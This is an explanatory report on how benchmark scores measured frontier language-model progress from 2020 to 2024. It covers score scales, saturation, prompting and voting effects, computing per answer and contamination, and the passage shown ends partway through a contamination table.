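# How fast frontier AI improved from 2020 to 2024, and what benchmark scores can show about the pace

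## What it means to measure the pace of AI progress

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Its developers train it rather than writing its rules by hand. They tune the program's adjustable numbers, called parameters, on a very large body of writing until it gets good at predicting the next word of a document. A large model that does this well can also translate a paragraph or answer exam questions. From 2020 on, a few companies, chiefly OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released a series of models that were increasingly good at such tasks.

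Several groups have estimated the pace of AI progress. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, finds that the best models of the kind that led until autumn 2024 gained about 6 points a year on its index. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that the length of task the best models could handle had doubled every 207 days since 2019. Both estimates may be right, but readers can't compare them without knowing how each was produced.

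A frontier model is one at or near the best measured performance on the day of its release, so the label depends on the date. GPT-4 was at the frontier in March 2023, but by July 2024 OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini had matched it on Epoch AI's index.

### The main releases, 2020 to 2024

GPT-3 is the usual starting point because people could give it a new task without retraining it. Earlier systems needed thousands of labelled examples and a new round of training for each task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) put a handful of solved examples into the text they gave the model, and it continued the pattern without any change to its parameters.

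Two years later, Google researchers extended the same technique by giving their model PaLM examples that spelled out the intermediate steps of each solution, a method known as chain-of-thought prompting. Narang and Chowdhery (2022) reported in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* that eight such examples were enough for PaLM to solve 58% of a set of grade-school math problems. The previous best, 55%, came from a version of GPT-3 that had extra training on 7,500 problems and used a calculator and a separate program to check answers.

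OpenAI trained o1 to write out its steps instead of relying on the prompt to elicit them. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes using reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, to teach the model to produce a long chain of thought before it answers. In the rest of this report, "reasoning model" means a model trained this way.

| Date | Model | Developer | What was new |
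|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion parameters; picked up tasks from a few examples in the prompt |
| April 2022 | PaLM | Google | 540 billion parameters; large gains in arithmetic from worked examples |
| End of November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | The basis of ChatGPT, which OpenAI tuned for conversation with the help of human rankings |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | Took images as well as text; scored around the top tenth on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had been around the bottom tenth |
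| Early 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | Edged past GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, by 0.3 points |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | Raised the record on that index to 128.8 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | Raised it again, to 130 |
| September 2024 (preview), December 2024 (full version) | o1 | OpenAI | The first reasoning model |

The table uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into one number. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus differ by 0.3 points, far less than the uncertainty in either score, so it is safer to say that the frontier barely moved on this index for a year.

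The models of 2020 to 2024 were a good deal weaker than today's. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, the top score was 162.5, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached in June. The record rose by about 16 points in the 21 months from GPT-4 to o1, and by a further 20 in the 18 months from o1 to Claude Fable 5.

### How a model gets a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. The score is usually the share of tasks a model gets right. MMLU, one of the best-known benchmarks, has about 14,000 multiple-choice problems in 57 subjects.

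Calculating that share requires several decisions. When Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 a multiple-choice test, they showed it some solved examples and the new question, then calculated how probable the model made each candidate answer as a continuation. They counted the most probable answer as the model's choice, rather than having it write a letter. Long answers come out less probable because they contain more words, so the team corrected for length on most tests. On three tests it used a different correction, which had worked better on practice questions. For open questions, the team had the model write an answer and compared it with a reference answer, sometimes requiring an exact match and sometimes giving credit for overlap. Scores also depended on the number of solved examples. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and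 71.2% with as many as the researchers could use.

Later tests use tasks that require many steps and some tools, such as finding and fixing a bug in a program. Testers wrap the model in a scaffold, the software that supplies tools and instructions and feeds the result of each step back to the model. The model and scaffold together are called an agent. The research organisation METR, where Kwa and most of that study's team worked, keeps a running record of such measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For each model listed, METR staff choose a scaffold using a small set of practice tasks, then run the agent six times on each real task, up to a limit on time and text. Human reviewers then check suspicious runs for cheating.

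A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its ceiling that it can no longer distinguish them. Further progress then barely changes the scores. OpenAI said it tested o1 on the AIME, a difficult competition for school students, because recent models did so well on two older mathematics benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K, that these were "no longer effective at differentiating models". PaLM's 58% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, had been a record in April 2022. METR (2026) described even its enlarged set of tasks for AI agents as nearly saturated, and since May 2026 it has warned that its estimates above 16 hours of human work are unreliable.

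### Four choices behind any rate

Calculating a rate of progress from benchmark scores requires choosing what to measure, what scale to use, and which models and dates to include. Published rates do not always make all four choices clear.

Measuring pace starts with choosing which score to track, because one model can have several on the same test. OpenAI published three scores for o1 on the 2024 AIME exams. The model averaged 74% when it answered each problem once, 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer out of 64 attempts, and 93% when a second program picked from 1,000. In December 2024 OpenAI added a stricter rule, under which a model solves a problem only if it gets it right in four out of four attempts. All of these are valid ways to measure, but a trend line that starts with single answers and ends with answers picked from 1,000 attempts would combine the gains from better models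 with the gains from more attempts.

The measured pace of progress depends on which models are included, because models released around the same time can differ widely. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 126, while stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b, a small model released the following month, scores 54. An average of all the models released that spring would be a poor measure of what the best systems could do. Epoch AI therefore draws its trend lines only through models that set a record for their type when they came out. The line for models without reasoning training rises 6 points a year, and the line for reasoning models rises 14. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, counts towards the slower line even though o1 came out earlier and scored higher. A line through the overall record-setters would leave out GPT-4.5 and would therefore be different.

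Measuring the pace of progress requires a date for each model, and a model can have several. OpenAI (2022) says the GPT-3.5 series finished training in early 2022, but the company had not announced it before ChatGPT appeared at the end of November (AIwire, 2022). OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. *OpenAI just added a new Pro subscription for ChatGPT* (Metz, 2024) reported the launch of an expanded version on 5 December, while Epoch AI lists the full model under 17 December. Kwa and colleagues date each model by its first public announcement. The original GPT-3 was no longer available to test, so they tested a later model that OpenAI advertised as equivalent and recorded the result under GPT-3's date. A few weeks' difference hardly matters over six years, but it can matter a great deal to a claim that progress sped up within a single year.

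### Reading the same scores as slowing or as steady

The choice of scale is the least visible of the four, but it can strongly affect the measured pace. Suppose the best models of three successive years score 40%, 80% and 90% on a test of 350 questions. The gain falls from 40 percentage points in the first interval to 10 in the second, so progress seems to have slowed to a quarter of its former pace.

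But a score cannot rise by 40 points from 80%. The ceiling is in the way, and the questions still unanswered are probably the hard ones. Researchers often allow for this by converting the score to its logit, the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. For a score p between 0 and 1,

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A score of 50% has a logit of zero. Going from 50% to 51% raises the logit by 0.04, while going from 98% to 99% raises it by 0.70, because the second step halves the remaining errors. In the invented case, the two gains become 1.79 and 0.81 in logits, so progress still slows, but to a little under half its former pace instead of a quarter.

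Now suppose that 30 of the 350 questions have a wrong answer in the key, so a model that answers them correctly gets no credit. Benchmarks do contain such errors. The highest score a model can get by answering correctly is then 320, and the odds of a right answer on the sound questions are 140 to 180, 280 to 40 and 315 to 5, each nine times the one before.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
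| Score | 40% | 80% | 90% |
| Gain in percentage points | | 40 | 10 |
| Logit | −0.41 | 1.39 | 2.20 |
| Gain in logit | | 1.79 | 0.81 |
| Logit on the 320 sound questions | −0.25 | 1.95 | 4.14 |
| Gain in logit on the sound questions | | 2.20 | 2.20 |

The same three scores can be read as a sharp slowdown or as perfectly steady progress, depending on the scale and on a fact about the answer key that most readers of a score chart would never learn. The release dates can also change the apparent pace. If the first two models came out in successive Decembers and the third in the middle of the following May, the plain logit would have risen at a constant rate, because the smaller gain took only five and a half months.

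There is a better argument for the logit than that it stretches the ends. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, start from the idea that a score follows an S-shaped curve as models get more capable: flat while the test is too hard, steep in the middle, flat again once it is too easy. They write this as

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D the difficulty of the benchmark, α a slope that depends on how widely the difficulty of its questions varies, and σ the function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which draws the S. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The logit is this function run backwards, so taking it of both sides leaves logit(score) = α(C − D). If capability grows by the same amount every year, the logit of the score then climbs in a straight line, and a bend in that line points to a real change of pace.

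That holds only where scores follow the S-curve. Blind guessing scores about 25% on a test with four options per question, and faulty questions lower the ceiling, but the plain formula accounts for neither. Near 0% and 100%, it also gives great weight to very few questions. In the last column of the invented table, two more right answers would add 0.5 to the logit on the sound questions, nearly a quarter of a year's progress. At exactly 0% or 100%, the logit has no finite value.

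### Three kinds of measure

The simplest measure is the score on a single benchmark, either raw or converted to a logit. Anyone can check it, but it covers only the few years between the first models that can do the test at all and the first that get a nearly perfect score.

A latent capability score, such as the ECI, avoids that limit by estimating both C in the formula above and the difficulty of each benchmark from results on many benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can then be placed on one scale, provided that other models' results link their tests.

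The third measure rates tasks by how long they take people. Kwa and colleagues timed skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks. They define a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, in human time, at which they predict the model succeeds half the time. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, OpenAI's leading model of April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. The horizon reflects the difficulty of the tasks rather than the model's speed. An agent with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

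## What individual benchmarks recorded from 2020 to 2024

Between 2020 and 2024 language models improved on nearly every test that researchers gave them, but each test could register only part of the rise. Seven benchmarks cover most of the ground:

- MMLU (2020) has multiple-choice questions that range from elementary mathematics to professional law.
- MATH (2021) has 12,500 problems from high school mathematics competitions.
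- GSM8K (2021) has word problems at the level of grade-school arithmetic.
- HumanEval (2021) has short programming exercises in the language Python, and a program checks whether the model's code works.
- BIG-Bench Hard (2022) has 23 kinds of task that researchers picked from a much larger collection because models still did worse on them than the average person.
- GPQA (2023) has graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Developers usually report results on its hardest part, the 198 "diamond" questions.
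- SWE-bench (2023) has real problems from open-source software projects, which a model must fix by editing the project's code.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU because models had caught up with people on two earlier language tests, GLUE and SuperGLUE, within about a year of each test's release. Students collected the questions from free sources such as practice material for medical licensing exams. Crowdworkers with no special training got 34.5% right. The team estimated that experts would get 89.8%, based on top test-takers' results on real exams where available and educated guesses elsewhere.

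MATH was much harder for models at first. Every problem in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) has one final answer, so a program can mark it by exact match and lucky guesses are rare. The first large language models tested on it scored between 3.0% and 6.9%, according to *Mind meets machine* (2023). A computer science PhD student who did not much like mathematics scored about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%.

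The table below lists leading results, though not every record. The results for GPT-4 and the best earlier systems come from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Most of the later results come from *simple-evals*, OpenAI's public collection of test code and scores. The SWE-bench figures, which cover AI systems in general, come from Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025), a chapter of its yearly AI Index.

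| Benchmark | Date | Model | Score | How it took the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2020 | UnifiedQA | 48.9% | Extra training on other question-answering tests |
| | May 2020 | GPT-3 | 43.9% | Five solved examples |
| | 2022 | Flan-PaLM | 75.2% | Extra training; five examples |
| | March 2023 | GPT-4 | 86.4% | Five examples |
| | December 2024 | o1 | 91.8% | No examples; long reasoning first |
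| MATH | 2021 | Best of the first models tested | 6.9% | Exact match of final answer |
| | November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo (preview) | 64.3% | No examples; written reasoning first |
| | December 2024 | o1 | 96.4% | Newer 500-problem version; long reasoning first |
| GSM8K | 2021 | GPT-3 | 55% | Extra training, a calculator and a separate checker |
| | 2022 | Chinchilla | 87.3% | Extra training; a second model ranked its answers |
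| | March 2023 | GPT-4 | 92.0% | Five examples with worked steps |
| HumanEval | 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 65.8% | CodeT, a method for choosing among several attempts |
| | November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo (preview) | 83.7% | No examples |
| | September 2024 | o1-preview | 92.4% | No examples; long reasoning first |
| GPQA | November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo (preview) | 42.5% | No examples; written reasoning first |
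| | December 2024 | o1 | 75.7% | No examples; long reasoning first |
| SWE-bench | 2023 | Best AI system | 4.4% | Edits to a software project |
| | 2024 | Best AI system | 71.7% | Edits to a software project |

The table has no row for BIG-Bench Hard. OpenAI left results on its parent collection, BIG-Bench, out of the GPT-4 report after finding that it had accidentally mixed portions of the collection into the model's training data, and *simple-evals* does not include the test. GPT-4's GSM8K score also needs a caveat, because OpenAI deliberately trained the model on some of that benchmark's practice problems. The test method, shown in the last column, changes almost as often as the model, so some of each rise may come from better ways of taking the test.

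### Floor, middle and ceiling

The formula in the previous section leaves out guessing and faulty answer keys, but two more numbers let it cover both. With g for the guessing rate and c for the highest score that a correct model can get, the curve becomes

score = g + (c − g) · σ(α(C − D)),

where C, D and α mean the same as before. Solving for capability gives a logit corrected for both limits:

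ln((score − g) / (c − score)) = α(C − D).

Near the bottom of this S-shaped curve, models can improve with almost no change in their scores. Hendrycks and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-3 on MMLU. The versions with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, about what guessing would give, while the version with 175 billion scored 43.9%. Someone looking only at MMLU would have seen no improvement up to 13 billion parameters and then a sudden breakthrough. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, the small versions already scored well above chance, and scores rose more smoothly with size.

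In the middle of the curve, scores can exaggerate progress. A small gain in capability raises the score about five times as much at the midpoint as it does a twentieth of the way from floor to ceiling, so a test can seem to show a burst of progress just because the best models have reached the steep part of the curve. The burst lasts longer when the questions are more varied, because scores start to rise earlier in some subjects than in others. GPT-3 averaged 43.9% on MMLU, but it scored 69% on US foreign policy and only 26% on college chemistry, which was still near the floor.

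Scores again change little near the maximum, even when models keep improving. OpenAI's o3, at its highest setting, beat o1 by 7.7 points on GPQA but by only 1.5 points on MMLU, where there was hardly any room left to improve.

### MMLU worked through

MMLU has the longest usable history of the seven tests. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in May 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% about 2.8 years later, in March 2023, and o1 scored 91.8% about 1.75 years after that, in December 2024. Both *simple-evals* and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, list the o1 score.

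| Scale | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | o1 | Gain per year, 2020–23 | Gain per year, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage correct | 43.9 | 86.4 | 91.8 | 15.2 | 3.1 |
| Logit, corrected for 25% guessing | −1.09 | 1.51 | 2.10 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Logit, corrected for guessing and a 93.5% ceiling | −0.96 | 2.16 | 3.67 | 1.12 | 0.87 |

Measured in percentage points, the pace falls to about a fifth of its earlier level. After correcting for guesses and taking the logit, it falls to a little over a third. With the ceiling set at 93.5%, it falls only to about four-fifths.

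Faulty questions limit the score a model can reach on MMLU, which can make improvement near that limit look smaller than it is. GPT-4 missed about 1,915 of the 14,079 test questions and o1 missed about 1,155, an apparent reduction of two fifths. But if 6.5% of the questions are faulty and every model is marked wrong on them, they account for about 915 of each model's misses. Excluding those, GPT-4 made about 1,000 mistakes and o1 about 240, a reduction of about three quarters.

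The 93.5% ceiling is an estimate. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) rechecked a sample of MMLU by hand and found errors in what it called a non-negligible share of the questions. Later scores are consistent with a ceiling near that level, as o3's best was 93.3%. A model could still score above the ceiling the formula gives, because when a question has two defensible answers, the model will sometimes pick the one in the key.

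The result is very sensitive to where the ceiling lies. The pace falls by about three tenths with a ceiling of 94%, and by about two fifths with one of 95%. The result is just as sensitive to o1's score. OpenAI's announcement of September 2024 listed 90.8% for o1 and 92.3% for o1-preview, but these figures appear to be swapped, because *simple-evals* lists 90.8% for o1-preview. If the last row of the table uses 90.8% for o1, the pace nearly halves between the two intervals, whereas it barely falls if the row uses 92.3%. The MMLU scores are good evidence that the fivefold drop is mostly an effect of the scale, but they don't show whether a smaller slowdown took place.

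### Do the scores really follow an S?

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted curves to the record scores on five of these tests, using 39 models released from 2019 to 2025. He tried a straight line and two S-shaped curves, the symmetrical logistic and the Gompertz, which approaches its ceiling more slowly than it leaves its floor. He chose among them using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which falls as the fit improves and rises with each extra adjustable number, so lower is better. Statisticians usually treat a difference of less than about 2 as too small to matter.

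| Benchmark | Record scores | Curve chosen | Fitted ceiling | AIC, better S-curve | AIC, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | Logistic | 94% | 25.9 | 27.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | Logistic | 92% | 16.7 | 29.6 |
| HumanEval | 10 | Gompertz | 104% | 34.7 | 37.0 |
| GSM8K | 10 | Straight line | none | 44.3 | 43.5 |
| MATH | 9 | Straight line | none | 43.5 | 36.0 |

Only GPQA and MATH give clear results, and those results are opposite. MMLU's fitted ceiling of 94% agrees with the estimate from faulty questions, but Krakauer fitted that four-parameter curve to seven points, and a straight line fits almost as well. HumanEval's fitted ceiling of 104% is impossible. The fits are too imprecise to forecast where scores on a test will level off, and the straight line fitted to MATH could not continue past 100%.

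Even if an S-curve fitted benchmark scores perfectly, it would show little about whether AI progress is slowing. The blog post *Large language models are not improving exponentially* criticised the business professor Ethan Mollick for drawing exponential curves through benchmark scores that cannot exceed 100%. The criticism is sound, because a curve that doubles every eight months soon passes 100%, and the latest GPQA scores had already fallen below Mollick's curve. But the post also took the S-curve's better fit as evidence of "logistic, slowing improvement in AI over time". That doesn't follow, because capability that rises by the same amount every year produces the same S, which flattens as scores approach the test's maximum. To find a slowdown in the models, one has to correct for this flattening and see whether any slowing remains, or use a test on which scores are still far from the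 maximum.

### The 2024 argument that progress was flattening

In April 2024, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus plotted MMLU scores for GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-4 and the newly released GPT-4 Turbo in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*. He saw two huge jumps followed by a very small step. He acknowledged that the test's ceiling limits gains, since a score cannot rise from 85% to 115%, and he thought the practical limit might be around 95%. His gut feeling was that models had not reached that limit yet.

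So he looked for a test without that problem and found Connections, a *New York Times* puzzle in which players sort 16 words into four groups. He guessed that bright people could solve 90% or more, and the models of the time were far below that. Here too he saw a large improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and a modest one from GPT-4 to two versions of GPT-4 Turbo. He added that five to seven recent models had matched GPT-4 but none was decisively ahead, although 13 months had passed and several companies were trying. He also said the models still hallucinated and made silly mistakes.

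Frontier progress appears to have slowed after GPT-4, and MMLU's ceiling does not fully explain the slowdown. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in March 2023, and *simple-evals* lists 86.7% for GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. Even with a ceiling of 93.5%, that is a gain of 0.05 on the corrected logit in 13 months, compared with 1.12 a year over the preceding period of nearly three years. Different prompts may account for some of the gap. But the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on many tests, also shows almost no improvement at the frontier from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus. Human Progress' *In awe* reports that Andrew White, a chemist at the non-profit FutureHouse, described surprise and disappointment at how little chatbots had improved as scientific helpers in the year and a half after GPT-4.

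Scores on other tests did rise during part of that time. *simple-evals* lists three versions of GPT-4 Turbo, all tested with the same kind of prompt. From the first, in November 2023, to the third, in April 2024, the score rose by 2 points on MMLU, 7 on GPQA and 9 on MATH. Marcus relied on MMLU because he could find no results for GPT-2 or GPT-3 on many other measures. Anyone who wants a long trend has the same problem. Tests with scores going back to 2020 are ones that the models of 2020 could take, and by 2024 the best models were close to the maximum score on them.

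The argument failed because it inferred a lasting plateau from one flat year. Marcus himself called his graphs tentative evidence at the time. Five months later OpenAI released o1-preview, which scored 87.1% on a collection of 436 Connections puzzles. The best single model until then, GPT-4o, had scored 26.5%. On MMLU, the corrected logit rose by about 1.5 in the eight months from GPT-4 Turbo to the full o1, which is twice the yearly pace of 2020 to 2023. White, too, said that the o1 series had changed things for science.

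Later in 2024, Marcus declared the case proved in *CONFIRMED*. He cited the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had said that adding more chips no longer brought matching gains, and a journalist's report that OpenAI's next model, Orion, showed GPT improvements slowing down. This claim is narrower, about the returns to making the same kind of model bigger, and o1 is weaker evidence against it than against the claim about AI as a whole. GPT-4.5, which had no reasoning training, scored 69.5% on GPQA, below the older o1 but 16 points above the best GPT-4o result, so even the narrower claim gets only mixed support.

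### How quickly tests saturate

Most of the tests in the table went from hard to nearly useless for ranking the best models in two to four years. MATH took three and a half years. The best language models scored below 7% in 2021, and in September 2024 OpenAI reported 94.8% for o1, higher than the Olympiad gold medallist's score. GSM8K came out in 2021, and the top score had reached 92% by March 2023. MMLU, which Hendrycks and colleagues had expected to be "an enduring and informative goalpost", lasted longer than most. The best models took about four years to reach the group's estimate of expert level.

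Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked at the problem across 60 text-only benchmarks. They found candidates in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025 and in widely cited papers, then added some to cover gaps such as multilingual tests. For each benchmark they took the scores of the top five models and asked whether the gap between first and fifth was larger than chance could explain. In symbols, they computed

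R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and saturation index = exp(−R²),

where s₁ and s₅ are the two scores and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. If the first and fifth models tie, the index is 1. If the gap is several times the standard error, the index is close to 0. They counted 0.7 or more as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached it.

The "nearly half" figure depends heavily on one setting. A few benchmarks in the sample have hundreds of thousands of questions, and to stop those from dominating, the team calculated the standard error as if each test had only the square root of its real number of questions. MMLU, which has 14,079 questions, was treated as having about 119. With top scores around 92%, MMLU then counts as highly saturated when the best five models score within about 2 points of each other. With the real number of questions, they would have to score within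 0.2 points. When the team switched to the real numbers, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band out of five, although their ranking by saturation hardly changed. The study is therefore more useful for comparing kinds of test than for counting how many are saturated. The index also measures only how close the top models' scores are to each other, so a test on which they all score 30% can get a high value.

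The two best predictors of saturation were a benchmark's age and its number of questions. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. That difference is too small to be statistically significant by itself, but age remained among the most consistent predictors when the team considered all the properties together. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, partly because the saturation formula gives them a smaller standard error, which makes the same gap between models larger relative to that error.

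Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between 52 public benchmarks and 8 private ones. This is surprising because many people expect a benchmark to last longer if its questions stay private, since developers then can't train on them, even by accident. With only eight private benchmarks, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Still, the result fits the ceiling explanation, because a model that can answer the questions without having trained on them will saturate a private test as surely as a public one. Asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice made no clear difference either.

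Having experts write or select the questions seemed to help benchmarks resist saturation. These benchmarks were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age, and several, including BIG-Bench Hard, could still distinguish the top models after years of use. However, the crowdsourced tests in the sample were older on average, and the team could not fully separate the effect of age from that of expert involvement. Expert questions may also simply be harder, so models would start with lower scores.

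### Why new tests show large first-year gains

As AI systems approach the maximum score on old tests, researchers build harder ones, and scores on these tend to rise the most. Stanford HAI summed up 2024 with the line "AI masters new benchmarks faster than ever." GPQA and SWE-bench came out in 2023. Within a year, the best score on GPQA rose by 48.9 points, and the share of SWE-bench problems that AI systems could solve rose from 4.4% to 71.7%.

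Part of this comes from which tests researchers choose to build. They have little reason to publish a new test that current models already pass. BIG-Bench Hard, for example, includes only tasks on which models still trailed people when it was created. Scores on a new benchmark therefore usually start low, and the next few gains in capability bring them into the range where they rise fastest, just when the benchmark is getting the most attention. New tests on which models score zero for years get less attention because there is no progress to report.

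If the builders also throw out individual questions that a particular model answers correctly, they add a second distortion. Suppose two equally good models each get half of 1,000 candidate questions right, and their mistakes are unrelated. The builders keep the 500 that the first model missed. On those, the first model scores zero and the second scores about 50%, so if the second came out a year later, it would look like an enormous advance. Real models share many of their mistakes, which makes the effect smaller, but it always favors the model that wasn't used to filter the questions.

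Raw scores can make the same progress look slow on one test and fast on another. From the GPT-4 Turbo preview of November 2023 to o1 in December 2024, the score on *simple-evals* rose by 7 points on MMLU and by 33 on GPQA. After correction for guessing and for MMLU's ceiling of 93.5%, the gains are nearly equal, at 1.8 logits on MMLU and 1.9 on GPQA.

Such close agreement is partly luck. SWE-bench scores rose by 4 logits in 2024, about twice as much, but that doesn't mean models improved twice as fast at software as at science, because the slope α differs from test to test. When all the questions on a test are about equally hard, α is large, and a modest gain in capability raises the score from near its minimum to near its maximum. Logits on SWE-bench and GPQA aren't comparable until someone estimates each test's slope on a common scale.

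## Why two scores on the same test may not be comparable

Even on a single test, a score can rise for reasons other than a better model. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes a benchmark result as

score = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε,

where θ is the model's ability, p the prompt or scaffold, r the computing budget for answering, j the grader and ε random error. The function h is specific to one version of one test. Anyone who draws a trend line through published scores is treating every change as a change in θ, though developers often changed p and r between one record and the next. Training can also prepare a model for one particular test, so that its score there overstates what it can do elsewhere.

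### Prompts and voting

GPT-3 gained 7 points on TriviaQA only from seeing more solved examples, a small effect by later standards. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, ran dozens of models on GSM8K with two different prompts. The first showed five solved problems from GSM8K's own practice set, while the second showed eight problems from elsewhere and phrased the final answer differently. A small mathematics model, deepseek-math-7b-rl, scored 18.7% with the first prompt and 76.0% with the second. The grading program marked answers wrong if they didn't follow the format of the GSM8K examples, which probably explains most of the 57-point gap.

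Stronger models' scores changed less, but some still fell by more than five points. GPT-4 Turbo scored 89.8% with the first prompt and 84.7% with the second, and one version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 89.5% to 80.2%. GPT-4's score rose by less than a point.

Majority voting, which counts the most common answer from many attempts, can add even more to a strong model's score. It helps because there are many ways to get a problem wrong and few ways to get it right, so the wrong answers scatter. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, tested it on Minerva, a version of PaLM that they had trained further on mathematical text. Minerva scored 33.6% on MATH with one answer per problem and 50.3% with a vote among 64. On GSM8K they had figures for both models under both methods:

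| GSM8K | One answer | Vote among 40 |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| Minerva | 58.8% | 78.5% |

When both models are scored the same way, Minerva beats PaLM by 2 or 4 points. Comparing PaLM's single answers with Minerva's answers chosen by vote would show a gain of 22 points. If PaLM's were chosen by vote and Minerva's were single answers, the comparison would show a loss of nearly 16.

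In December 2023, *Gemini*, Google's technical report on its new models, reported an MMLU score of 90.0% for the largest one, Gemini Ultra. The previous best was GPT-4's 86.4%. Gemini Ultra's score was the first above the 89.8% that Hendrycks and colleagues had estimated for human experts. Google sampled 32 chains of thought per question and took the consensus answer if enough of them agreed. If not, it used the answer the model gave without written reasoning. GPT-4's score came from a plain prompt with five examples.

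| MMLU | Five examples | Consensus method, 32 samples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.4% | 87.3% |
| Gemini Ultra | 83.7% | 90.0% |

Gemini Ultra scores 2.7 points below GPT-4 when both are given five examples, but 2.7 points above it when both use the consensus method. Switching to the consensus method raised Gemini Ultra's score by about 6 points and GPT-4's by about 1, so subtracting the same amount from every model's score would not correct for the effect of prompting.

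Better prompting mostly makes progress look faster than it was, because researchers developed the techniques after 2020 and applied them to newer models. When the older record, such as GPT-3's 55% on GSM8K, used an elaborate method and the newer score did not, progress looks slower than it was.

### Computing time spent on an answer

Brown and colleagues scored GPT-3 on multiple-choice questions without having it write anything, which takes very little computation. o1 writes a long chain of thought before each answer. OpenAI found that on the 2024 AIME exams, GPT-4o solved 12% of problems on average and o1 solved 74% with one answer per problem, but o1 used far more computation for each answer.

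A fixed budget would change the comparison, but how much depends on the limit chosen. Limiting o1 to a few words per answer would prevent it from doing most of what OpenAI trained it to do. Epoch AI instead let the older GPT-4o generate more text on GPQA, either by revising its answers repeatedly or by voting among many of them. The Decoder reported that GPT-4o still scored well below o1-preview after writing a million tokens (word fragments, the unit in which developers count text). Epoch AI extrapolated that $1,000 worth of output would still leave it more than 10 points behind. So most of o1's lead on that test seems to come from training that taught it to use the extra time well, rather than from the extra time alone.

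Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates the combined effect of reasoning training and longer answers. Epoch fitted an S-curve relating GPQA scores to the computing power used in training, and estimated that to match o1, a model without reasoning training would need roughly nine times what OpenAI had used for GPT-4o. That figure counts everything o1 gained from longer answers as a gain from reasoning training, so it is not a fixed-budget comparison either.

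Even the same model can be tested with different budgets. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of abstract puzzles, tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 with separate settings for reasoning effort and the number of samples. A low cap on answer length also makes newer, wordier models look worse than they are. Zhang and colleagues found that the usual testing software cut answers off at 256 tokens, before some models had finished reasoning, so they raised the limit to 1,000.

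On balance, the growth in computing per answer makes progress in what a fixed sum buys look faster than it was. The extra computing is still a legitimate part of progress in what the best system can do at any price.

### Contamination

Contamination means that a model's training data contained test questions or their answers. It should get worse as a test ages, because people copy and discuss the questions online. It therefore tends to favour newer models and make progress look faster than it was.

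Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured it by creating a new version of GSM8K, called GSM1k. They hired people to write problems in the same style without help from language models. They kept 1,205 of the 2,108 drafts, first discarding problems when a second person got a different answer, then removing more so that the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

The comparison only works if GSM8K and GSM1k are equally hard, and three checks suggest they are close. Shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, people picked out the GSM1k problem 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, a group of 14 people solved an average of 4.1 problems each from GSM8K and 4.4 from GSM1k. GPT-2 and another model, both too early to have been trained on GSM8K, did about equally badly on both tests. If anything, GSM1k is slightly easier, so the score drops below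 may be a little too small.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
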